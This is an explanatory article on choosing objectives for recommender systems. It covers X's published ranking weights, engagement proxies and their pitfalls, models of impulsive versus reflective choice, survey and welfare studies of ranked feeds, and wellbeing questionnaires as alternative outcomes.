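# Choosing what recommender systems should achieve: intended outcomes beyond engagement and clicks

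## How a recommender system gets its objective

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection for a particular person and usually ranks them. Shops use these systems to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social networks to fill users' feeds. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the modern kind to the early 1990s. In 1992, researchers at Xerox PARC built Tapestry, an email filter that used other readers' opinions. GroupLens followed in 1994, and it found people whose past ratings of news items were similar to a given user's and recommended what those people had rated highly.

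A recommender system can only rank posts by a number, and somebody has to decide what that number represents. It could be the chance of a click, the expected minutes of viewing, a predicted star rating, or the chance that the user will think tomorrow that the time was well spent. Two services with the same posts, users and prediction software will show quite different feeds if their staff make different choices.

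### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

X (formerly Twitter) publishes much of the code behind its default feed, For You, which makes the steps easy to follow. The first step, retrieval, uses a fast search because X has too many posts to examine each one closely for every user. The search gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows, along with posts from strangers that a model selects from the whole network. In the next step, prediction, a neural network called Phoenix uses the user's recent activity to estimate the probability that they will like each candidate, reply to it, repost it, mark it "Not interested" and so on. Most of these actions count as engagement, the field's term for anything a user does to an item, including clicking, commenting and spending time viewing it.

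That leaves a long row of probabilities for each post, and a feed needs one number. Engineers call the formula that produces it a value function. In its usual form it multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action and w₁ is the weight the company has given that action. The system filters out posts it should not show, sorts the rest by score, and uses the top of the list as the feed.

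Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (August 2026) that X had added the ranking weights to its public code. According to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, a predicted like carried a weight of 0.5, a predicted reply 5 and a predicted "Not interested" −43. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) gives the same figures for likes and replies, though the two outlets disagree about follows. It adds that each weight applies to the probability that a specific viewer will act, not to the number of people who have already acted.

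Take those three weights and two posts with invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A: a friend's holiday photo | Post B: a stranger's jibe at a football club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Score | | 0.107 | 0.196 |

Post A, the photo, earns 0.100 for likes and 0.050 for replies and loses 0.043, for a score of 0.107. Post B, the jibe, earns 0.025 for likes and 0.300 for replies and loses 0.129, for a score of 0.196, so it ranks first. Cutting the weight on replies from 5 to 1 lowers the photo's score to 0.067 and the jibe's to −0.044, which puts the photo first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of about 3.2. One person can therefore reverse the ranking by changing this weight, even though the posts, the reader and the predictions stay the same.

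In production, a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments that depend on context, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a daylong workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Facebook, for example, decided in 2021 to stop ranking political posts higher because of predicted comments or shares.

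Companies also keep changing the weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted this in 2023, when Twitter had already edited its published table once. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code, reports that the "Not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, when a like had a weight of 0.708. This is one user's reading, not an audit, but it is consistent with what the Institute described.

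### Targets, proxies and reward models

Giving replies a weight of 5 amounts to judging that they are worth having, but the formula doesn't specify for whom or why.

The intended outcome, or target, is the effect that a recommender's makers want it to have on people. The makers of a news app might want readers to end the week better informed. They may have no way to measure that directly, so they pick a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in its place, such as the number of articles a reader finishes. The proxy is still unknown for an article the reader has not yet opened, so the system needs a reward model, which learns from limited feedback to predict the outcome of any recommendation. The system then maximises the predicted outcome. In X's feed, Phoenix and the value function together act as the reward model, learning from the posts people have seen and reacted to in order to score posts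 they have not seen.

Finishing articles may be a poor measure of whether a reader is informed, and the model may also be bad at predicting which articles a reader will finish. Optimising the system's score strongly enough can make either fault worse, which is called over-optimisation.

People also learn to produce a proxy without the thing it stands for. If predicted replies raise a post's rank, some users will write posts just to get replies. Mick reports that X now labels such posts and that, according to X's description of the label, predicted replies no longer count towards their rank. He could not confirm that X had switched on the last part of this mechanism. Still, the label suggests that X's engineers wanted something more specific than replies.

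Platforms use engagement because it is plentiful, arrives within seconds, and attaches to a single item, which is what a formula for scoring items needs. Ranking by engagement also seems to help retention, meaning whether and how often users come back to the service, which companies care about a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues collect several experiments in which platforms gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order. At Facebook, time spent fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the ordinary feed in each experiment also used many ranking terms besides predicted engagement.

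### Four levels of objective

Retention describes a person's behaviour over weeks or months, so a company can't put it directly into a formula that scores one post for one viewer. The company ends up choosing its outcome several times, for different decisions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform may be said to "maximise" something.

| Level | What people use it for | Typical measures |
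|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to posts that break the rules |
| Holdback objective | Judging a team's work, usually over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout group of users who did not get the new features | Change in daily active users, in posts seen, in quality |
| Launch objective | Deciding whether to release a feature, after a test of one to two weeks | Change in clicks, in posts seen, in quality |
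| Value function objective | Scoring each item for each user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

"Quality" here means a score that an item gets regardless of who is looking at it, for instance from a classifier that detects clickbait.

The claim that a platform maximises engagement can be true of its ranking formula but false of the company. For example, a company's directors may want daily active users to grow, while its product managers release whatever raises clicks over two weeks and its formula adds up predicted likes. These objectives align only as long as likes lead to clicks and clicks bring people back.

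A short test can favour the feed that does worse for retention in the long run, as happened at both YouTube and Facebook. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid in style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. A team that judged the change by a two-week launch test on watch time would have rejected it. Facebook ran something like the reverse experiment, removing many of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. A month later, those users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but two years later they were less active than everyone else. The YouTube figures come from a manager's account in a 2017 book and the two-year Facebook result from a 2023 book, so the size of both effects should be treated with some caution.

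An obvious remedy is to find the weights in the formula that produce the most retention. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a hard statistical problem on which the industry has no agreed method. Experiments give trustworthy answers, but each one has to be large and long, so a company can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations of weights. Records of ordinary use are far more abundant and yield more precise estimates, but those estimates are biased because people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways the records don't capture. An analyst cannot easily tell whether commenting brings people back or whether devoted users comment more.

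Practitioners rely instead on rules of thumb. The workshop's participants thought that actions which take more time, effort or intent tend to matter more for retention, so a long comment would matter more than a short one, and a bookmark more than a passing glance. The best-known application is YouTube's 2012 switch from maximising clicks alone to maximising clicks together with watch time. The company reported fewer clicks at first and better retention later. The new proxy was still a form of engagement, and YouTube counted the switch a success because of retention. Neither the proxy nor retention shows whether viewers were better off.

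### How academic research chooses

Most academic researchers have no live feed to experiment on. They work with logs, which are files in which a company or research group has recorded who rated, clicked or bought what. Relying on logs has strongly influenced what the field tries to achieve.

Castells and Jannach give the standard formal statement of the problem. Given a set of users U and a set of items I, a utility function f assigns a number to each pair of a user and an item. The system recommends to each user u the item i for which f(u, i) is largest, or the N items with the largest values. This definition does not specify what utility is. GroupLens and its successors used ratings as a proxy, assuming that the items a person would rate highest are the most useful ones. Newer work relies more on logged behaviour, recorded as 1 if the person viewed or bought the item and left blank otherwise.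 Castells and Jannach point out that a purchase does not show that the buyer liked the item.

The usual test hides part of the log and measures how well the algorithm predicts it. One common measure is precision at k, the share of the top k recommendations that are among the hidden items. Suppose a researcher hides the four films a viewer watched last month. Using only her earlier history, the algorithm recommends five films, and two of them are among the hidden four. Its precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.4. If another algorithm's five recommendations include three of the hidden films, it scores 0.6, and the researcher reports it as the better method.

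The algorithm with three hits may be better, but those hits may be sequels that the viewer would have watched without any help. The first algorithm's three misses may include a film that she would have loved and has never heard of, since a blank in the log can mean either that she disliked a film or that nobody showed it to her. Castells and Jannach observe that recommendation is often meant to change what people do, by making them aware of better choices, and a test against what people did anyway cannot measure that effect. Ratings are also noisy, since people who rate the same item twice often give different answers. This noise limits how low any algorithm's prediction error can go, and researchers call this limit the magic barrier. Near it, a slightly lower error is weak evidence of better recommendations.

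Jannach and Castells describe choosing an accuracy measure as the last step in a process that starts with the recommender's purpose. That purpose is to create value for the user, who wants relief from too much choice, or for the provider, who wants sales. The provider then picks performance indicators that should change if the purpose is met, such as customer retention or sales figures. The computational task comes next, typically estimating how relevant each item is to each user, along with a measure such as precision for comparing algorithms. Academic work tends to abstract from particular businesses and uses, so in practice it starts at the computational task and accepts the earlier steps without examining them.

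Jannach, Said and colleagues (2024), in *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, argue that trust in offline accuracy is misplaced. They say the typical paper of the past twenty-five years proposes a new algorithm, tests it on data about films or shopping, and measures how accurately it predicts, without involving any people. The field now has hundreds of such algorithms, perhaps thousands, and researchers have tried very few of them on real users. Gains in accuracy on old data do not reliably produce value for consumers or businesses. Their best-known example is the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings more accurately. Netflix never put the winning solution into production, and its staff later wrote with some disappointment that offline results only weakly predicted a model's success once deployed.

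An example from education shows why designers have to choose a recommender's purpose first. Suppose a model forecasts how well a student would do on each piece of course material. One recommender could use the forecast to suggest material that the student will enjoy and master. Another could use it to find gaps in her knowledge and suggest material that addresses them. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but the recommendations are nearly opposite, and the first recommender may end up offering only easy courses. Someone has to follow students over time to learn which recommender teaches more.

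*RS4Good*, an opinion paper, is a little harsh on offline tests of prediction accuracy. These tests are inexpensive, other researchers can repeat them, and they put no user at risk. An algorithm that cannot predict anything about a person is also unlikely to help that person much. Accuracy is useful once someone has chosen the right thing to predict, but the paper is right that few researchers deliberately make that choice.

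### X's change of October 2026

In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced two changes to the For You feed. A new ranking model would predict more accurately how long a user will view a post, and a new retrieval model would find posts that people read from beginning to end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* and other coverage described the changes as a shift from likes and reposts to attention.

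The change is less abrupt than it sounds. X's published system already predicted viewing time, as Tom's Guide itself notes. Social Media Today's *New Analysis Reveals How X is Evolving its Feed Algorithm* reproduces an August 2023 post in which Musk was already telling users that the algorithm recommended posts based on how long people spent on them. The retrieval model more clearly has a new objective, because reading to the end now helps decide which posts become candidates at all. The ranking model, as Musk described it, improves a prediction and does not necessarily involve any change of weight.

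A better prediction can reorder a feed even when its weight stays the same. If a crude model predicts eight seconds of viewing for every post, viewing time adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the order. Once a more accurate model predicts three seconds for one post and forty for another, viewing time can change how they rank. A prediction with a weight of zero has no effect, however accurate it is. Mick found one in X's code in December, an estimate of whether the viewer will finish a video.

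IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* reports that X has not disclosed how much influence the new models have relative to existing signals, or whether all users have received them. X published weights for the older signals in August, two months before the announcement, so they don't show how much the new models count. Musk also posted a chart of "user active seconds", a measure of total time on the service, and claimed exponential growth. Nobody outside the company has verified the chart, and Musk offered no evidence, such as a comparison with a holdout group, that would separate the effect of the new models from everything else that X had changed.

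The announcement covers the top and bottom of the hierarchy described by Cunningham and colleagues, using time as the measure at both levels, but omits the experiments in between. In the two outlets' reports, Musk names no benefit to readers from longer viewing. IBTimes UK notes that a heated argument may hold a reader's attention, just as a useful explanation does.

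## Why clicks and viewing time can misstate what users value

A company that ranks by likes or viewing time can answer its critics by saying that it only gives people what they want. On this view, a user who watches cookery videos for an hour and skips the news shows what she values more honestly than she would in a questionnaire. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for this reasoning, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. Anyone who treats a rise in engagement as a benefit to users relies on it.

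Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, split the assumption that clicks show what benefits users into two parts. The first is that every item has a place on a single scale of benefit for each user. The second is that a user who sees several items always picks the one highest on that scale. If both parts hold, a log of clicks is also a log of benefits. Anwar and colleagues trace the objection to this assumption within the field to Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen's *Behaviorism Is Not Enough* (2016). Behaviourism was the school of psychology that studied what people do and set aside what they report. Ekstrand and Willemsen thought that recommender research was doing the same, and their subtitle proposed "listening to users" as the remedy.

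Evidence against the assumption that behavior reveals preferences is older than social media feeds. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, in which customers watched films in a different order from the one in their queues. The queues recorded what customers planned to watch, while the returns recorded what they felt like watching that evening. Both are behavior, so the assumption gives no way to decide which one shows what customers preferred.

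### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl, and even a kind host who guesses wrong makes things worse. The paper's model likewise assumes a platform that tries to make its users happy and ignores advertising revenue, so that any harm comes from misreading the data.

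In the model, a user views a stream of items one at a time. She has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which the paper labels system 1 and system 2. The impulsive self reacts first. If an item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the content.

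The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested. After each item it stays interested with probability q, which the paper calls span. Viewing an item also takes time the user could have spent on something else worth W.

A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user stays whichever self is in control. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user leaves as soon as an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. Until then she views a further p/(1 − p) items on average, which give the reflective self nothing and cost W each. Adding the phases together gives the expected number of items, T, and the expected net value, S:

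T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing what will happen if it does. If S would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose an item is worth 2 on average and the alternative is worth 1. The company starts with content that does not appeal to impulse and then tries some changes.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed (T) | Net value (S) |
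|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Pulls harder on the impulsive self | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Pulls harder still | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from five items to nine. One nearly doubles the value the user gets and the other cuts it by four-fifths, but an engineer who sees only session lengths would report both as equally successful. The last row shows the effect of continuing to raise p. Sessions grow to ten items as p approaches 5/6, at which point the visit is worth nothing to the user, and beyond that the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users abruptly delete their accounts. They prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the level that maximises engagement always leaves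 the user with a net value of zero.

In practice, content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too. The paper covers this case by letting value rise with moreishness. If each item is worth 2 + p in the example above, raising p from 0 to about 0.55 lengthens the session from 5 items to 6.2 and raises its value from 5 to 6.5. Over this range, maximising engagement is good for the user. Raising p further, to about 0.90, lengthens the session to 14.5 items but reduces its value to zero. Session length increases throughout, so it cannot be used to detect when the session's value starts to fall.

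Engagement can also diverge from value when users are not acting on impulse. Raghavan's (2022) summary, also titled *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video solves her problem in five minutes, but a series of muddled ones keeps her watching for an hour because she still wants the answer. In the model's terms, the muddled series has a longer span and a lower value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, the engaging content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

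They also prove that if nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, the content that maximises engagement is close to the best for the user. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Their paper is therefore an argument for finding out what sort of content a service has, and does not support the view that engagement is always a bad objective.

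The model's most disputable assumption is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. S leaves out pleasure that only the impulsive self feels. Somebody who regrets an evening of silly videos may have enjoyed it, and the regret may be mere snobbery. Giving impulsive pleasure some weight weakens the result but does not remove it. In the third row of the table, the user views four items after her reflective self has lost interest. If each of those gave 0.5 of pleasure, the session would be worth 3 instead of 1, which is still less than the 5 she had at the start. The longer session would stop being a loss only if the extra items were worth at least as much as whatever else she could be doing.

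### Temptation and the film nobody watches

Kleinberg and colleagues explain how long people stay. Anwar and colleagues use a related idea to explain which item people pick. In their model each item has two properties for a given user: enrichment, which is the value she really wants from it, and temptation, which is its pull on her at the moment of choosing. She picks whatever has the highest choice score:

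choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and varies by user. The user can also choose something off the platform, which the paper calls an outside option and scores in the same way. Here is an invented evening for a user with λ = 0.4.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical epic | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Good thriller | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
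| Reality show | 4 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Scrolling on her phone (outside option) | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |

A service that learns from her past choices will recommend the reality show, which gives her 4 units of enrichment. A service that recommends only the epic does worse, because she picks up her phone instead and gets 1. If the service recommends only the thriller, she gets 6. If it then adds the reality show for variety, she watches that instead and gets 4, so an extra recommendation can leave her worse off.

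One of the authors chose a high-minded film, the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, as their first Netflix DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a fifteen-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

The outside option can also be better than anything on the platform. If the student's alternative is revising for an exam instead of using her phone, with an enrichment of 10 and a temptation of 1, its choice score is 4.6, so she would stop revising even for the epic. The platform would then serve her best by recommending nothing, but that would never score highest on any measure of engagement.

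Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the chance that the user will choose something else. The proof assumes that the platform knows each item's enrichment and temptation, each user's λ, and how likely each outside option is. To estimate these quantities from data, they assume that people weigh enrichment more heavily when rating a film than when choosing one. Their method beat rival methods in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, but they did not test it on live users. They also say that the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where users have more or less consumed a post once they see it.

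### What Twitter users said about the posts chosen for them

These models show that users' behaviour can differ from their preferences, but they can't show how often this happens. Measuring that requires asking users about the items an engagement-based system picked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

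Participants installed a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline while an overlay kept them from reading the tweets. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in shuffled order. For each tweet, they judged which emotions its author expressed, said how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also judged its slant and its hostility to the other side, and said how it made them feel about each side.

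The chronological timeline served as the control because an angry feed might reflect a user's preference for following angry people. Both timelines draw on the same user's accounts, so differences between them come from the ranking rather than from whom the user follows. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

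The table shows the main differences in units of standard deviation, which are based on how widely answers varied in the chronological timeline. A positive number means the engagement-ranked timeline scored higher.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

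The engagement-ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, participants thought worse of the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better of their own (by 0.08). Readers can misjudge an author's mood, so Milli and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the questions about the tweets themselves and got similar results.

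The +0.06 means that users liked the tweets selected by engagement ranking more than the unranked ones, but only slightly, which is awkward for both critics and defenders of engagement ranking. As a rough guide, treating the answers as if they followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked timeline would score higher on this question than one from the chronological timeline about 52% of the time. It would be the angrier of the two about 63% of the time. Among political tweets, the one from the ranked timeline would score higher only about 45% of the time, so for those the revealed-preference assumption wrongly predicts which timeline users prefer.

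A further analysis by Milli and colleagues gives some reason to believe that participants reported what they really wanted, not just what sounded respectable. The researchers re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by whether that person had said they wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and people trying to look respectable would probably have rejected those too. However, a feed built on these answers may be more one-sided.

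The study measured responses at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the effects on political feeling last. Its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and participants answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, which is not how people normally read Twitter. None of these limits would obviously reverse the result for political tweets, but I would not expect the exact figures to hold for today's X, which has changed its ranking repeatedly since.

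### Does coming back show that a visit was worthwhile?

Retention is a better argument for engagement ranking than clicks are. Returning to an app the next day is a more considered choice than scrolling past one more post, and people who feel cheated by a service can stop using it. If engagement ranking brings people back, perhaps they approve of it on reflection.

Ranked feeds do seem to bring users back. Twitter's group with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and it had been running since 2016, so novelty can't explain the gap. Cunningham and colleagues, who take the 38% figure from a 2022 paper by Jack Bandy and Tomo Lazovich, add that several platforms have kept such groups and found lower retention as well as less time spent, with effects that lasted for months or years. Time spent also fell in similar tests on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Twitter's chronological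 group saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher than users with the ranked feed, although the ranked feed also used measures of quality.

The 38% figure is weaker evidence against the two-selves argument than it looks. Posts seen per day depend on how often people visit and how long they stay, and if the argument is right, length of stay is an unreliable measure of what users value. Return visits are the relevant evidence, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives a way to work out how much they reveal.

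Two users, Ana and Ben, see the earlier content, with v = 2 and q = 0.8. Ana's other activities are worth 1 per item and Ben's are worth 1.5. The company gradually makes its content more moreish.

| p | Who visits | Items per visitor | Items per person, counting both | Ana's net value | Ben's net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Both | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | Ana only | 9 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 |

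At p = 0.8, viewing per visitor has risen sharply, but Ben has left and total viewing is down, so a company that counts its visitors will notice that something is wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend comparing session length with the number of visitors, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest junk food. At p = 0.5, this comparison shows no problem because both users still come and both view more. Every number on the dashboard has improved or held steady, even though Ana has lost a fifth of her benefit and Ben more than half of his.

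A return visit shows that the user, on reflection, expects the visit to be better than the alternative, but not how much better, or whether last year's feed was better. Retention can therefore reveal when a service has become worse than not using it for some users, but it will miss a decline in quality for users who still have a reason to return.

Return visits indicate what users value only if users decide whether to visit on reflection rather than on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a user who sees a platform's video inside another app, because a friend shared it there, never gets to make that decision. Their model also leaves out habit, which they acknowledge may play a large part in overuse. If users open the app automatically, their return visits are as impulsive as their scrolling.

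Milli and colleagues expected the ranked timeline to make readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. They reasoned that companies test their rankings for retention and that people return to things that make them feel good. The timeline did make readers a little happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but it also made them sadder, more anxious and, above all, angrier. Their prediction was the only one of the five main hypotheses that the data did not support.

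### Consumer surplus at Wayfair, viewing at Netflix

Economists have tried to measure the benefit of personalisation more directly, usually as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid for something and the price she paid. Robert Donnelly, Ayush Kanodia and Ilya Morozov estimated it in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024), using a large field experiment at Wayfair, an online furniture shop. According to a summary in Uğurel and Yabe's *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), personalised rankings benefited consumers substantially compared with showing everyone the same bestsellers, though the gains were unevenly spread.

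This is good evidence that personalisation can help people, especially since a sofa costs real money. The buyer usually thinks about it for a while, so her choice comes close to what she would want on reflection. But economists infer surplus from what people choose, so the estimate assumes that choices reveal what people value and can't also test that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for sofas but much less so for a feed, where each choice is free and takes a second. The comparison with a bestseller list also concerns only whether to personalise, and a company could personalise a feed just as thoroughly around what users say they value.

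An uneven spread matters because an average gain can include many losses. Uğurel and Yabe simulated travellers choosing where to go in their free time. A standard recommender left 43.8% of them better off than their own choice would have, and 39.7% worse off. Because the travellers were simulated, these percentages are little evidence about real people, but a rise in average welfare would not have shown that some travellers were worse off.

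In a larger study of real viewers, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of choice to the viewing of two million American Netflix subscribers, who had about 7,000 titles to pick from. They then used the model to estimate what would happen under simpler recommenders.

| Replacement for the current system | Estimated change in engagement |
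|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, the approach Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

Despite the word "value" in its title, the study measures whether a subscriber watched a show or film for some minimum number of minutes on a given day. Zielnicki and colleagues write that they "refrain from making precise claims about the user value" of the recommendations, but they argue that engagement and variety are associated with long-term satisfaction and retention, and that higher retention should reflect some benefit to consumers. All but one of them work for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the other was a paid contractor.

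Consumer surplus also can't be estimated on Netflix the way it can at a shop, because subscribers pay nothing extra to watch a title, so there is no price from which to infer how much they wanted it. The model adds a bonus to the appeal of any title that Netflix recommends, and sets the size of the bonus to best fit the viewing data. The bonus could equally reflect useful information, such as learning that a film exists and suits the viewer's taste, or the pull of a large picture at the top of the screen.

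A randomised experiment tested the model by showing some categories of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. The model predicted behaviour impressively well, but this neither supports nor weakens the two-selves argument, because a model can predict perfectly that somebody will watch the reality show without showing whether they value it.

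Zielnicki and colleagues examined why viewers to whom Netflix had recommended a title watched it more than average viewers who had not seen the recommendation. About 51% of the gap arose because the first group was more likely to watch the title anyway, and 7% came from the effect that a recommendation has on anybody. The remaining 42% arose because Netflix had picked people on whom a recommendation would have an unusually large effect. In the terms of Anwar and colleagues, these may be people the film would enrich or people it would tempt, and both would look the same in the viewing data. To distinguish them, the researchers would have had to ask viewers afterwards whether they were glad they had watched, or find out what they would otherwise have done with the evening.

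## Defining the outcome by its intended effect

Before researchers ask viewers whether they were glad they watched something, they must decide when to ask and what to ask about. Suppose a student spends her evenings on short videos that mock supporters of a party she dislikes. She laughs at most of them. On Sunday she wishes she had gone to bed earlier all week. After a month of short nights she is tired and listless, and she thinks worse of the neighbours who vote for that party. Researchers could judge this feed a success or a failure, depending on which effects they measured.

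### What a recommender could aim for

The quickest of these effects is momentary satisfaction, or how much a user likes an item while viewing it or just afterward. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) reports that Facebook has asked users whether single posts were worth their time, and that YouTube asks them to rate videos it has already recommended. The review has 21 authors, from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify, the BBC and elsewhere.

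Satisfaction on reflection is a user's judgment after some time to think. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) suggests showing people a summary of what they saw and did over the past month and asking how well it matched their goals. Some technology companies use a version of this called the regret test.

Wellbeing is how a person's life is going as a whole. The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation (how satisfied people are with their lives), affect (what they feel from day to day) and eudaimonia (whether their lives seem meaningful). Mental-health symptoms are narrower signs that clinicians use to recognise an illness such as depression, and they are the usual outcome in clinical trials of treatments for it.

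Recommender systems can affect people who never use them. Jonathan Stray's *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021) is about one such effect, hostility between political groups. Researchers often measure this hostility with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Intended outcome | Who proposes it | When it appears | A common measure |
|---|---|---|---|
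| Momentary satisfaction | Facebook and YouTube, through surveys about single items | Seconds to a day | "Was this post worth your time?" |
| Satisfaction on reflection | Stray and colleagues (2021) | Days to a month | A rating of the past month's feed, with no agreed wording |
| Wellbeing | Stray and colleagues (2022) | Weeks to years | WHO-5 |
| Fewer mental-health symptoms | Clinicians and makers of mental-health apps | Two weeks or more | PHQ-9 |
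| Less hostility between groups | Jonathan Stray | Weeks to years | Feeling thermometer |

Outcomes near the top of the table are easier to measure and to trace to a particular post. Those lower down matter more to most people, but many things besides a feed affect them. Outcomes can also conflict. A report from a war zone may upset a reader but leave her better informed, while a post mocking the opposing party may please her but make her more hostile. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a set of field experiments with re-ranked feeds, measured both personal and social outcomes.

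### Two questionnaires, item by item

The WHO-5 is a wellbeing questionnaire that the World Health Organization developed in the 1990s. It has five statements, the first of which is "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits", according to *Impact of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Pandemic on Psychological Well-Being*. The other four, in order, are about feeling calm, being active, waking up rested and having an interesting daily life.

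People rate how often each statement was true over the past fourteen days, from "at no time" (0) to "all of the time" (5). The researcher adds the five answers and multiplies the total by four to get a score from 0 to 100. According to *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9*, a score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing and a possible mental-health condition.

If the student answers 3, 2, 2, 1 and 3, her total is 11 and her score is 44. Suppose she then stops watching at midnight, and two weeks later her answer about waking rested has risen from 1 to 3 and her answer about feeling calm from 2 to 3. Her score is now 56. *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*, a trial that used the WHO-5, treats a change of 10 points as clinically relevant. Each step on one item is worth 4 points, so a person's answers must move at least three steps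 in total to pass that threshold.

The WHO (2024) edition is licensed for non-commercial use, so a company building the questionnaire into its product might need permission.

The PHQ-9 measures depression with nine items, which match the nine criteria that American psychiatrists use to diagnose a major depressive episode. One item is "Little interest or pleasure in doing things". People rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3), so totals run from 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* cites a change of 5 points as clinically relevant.

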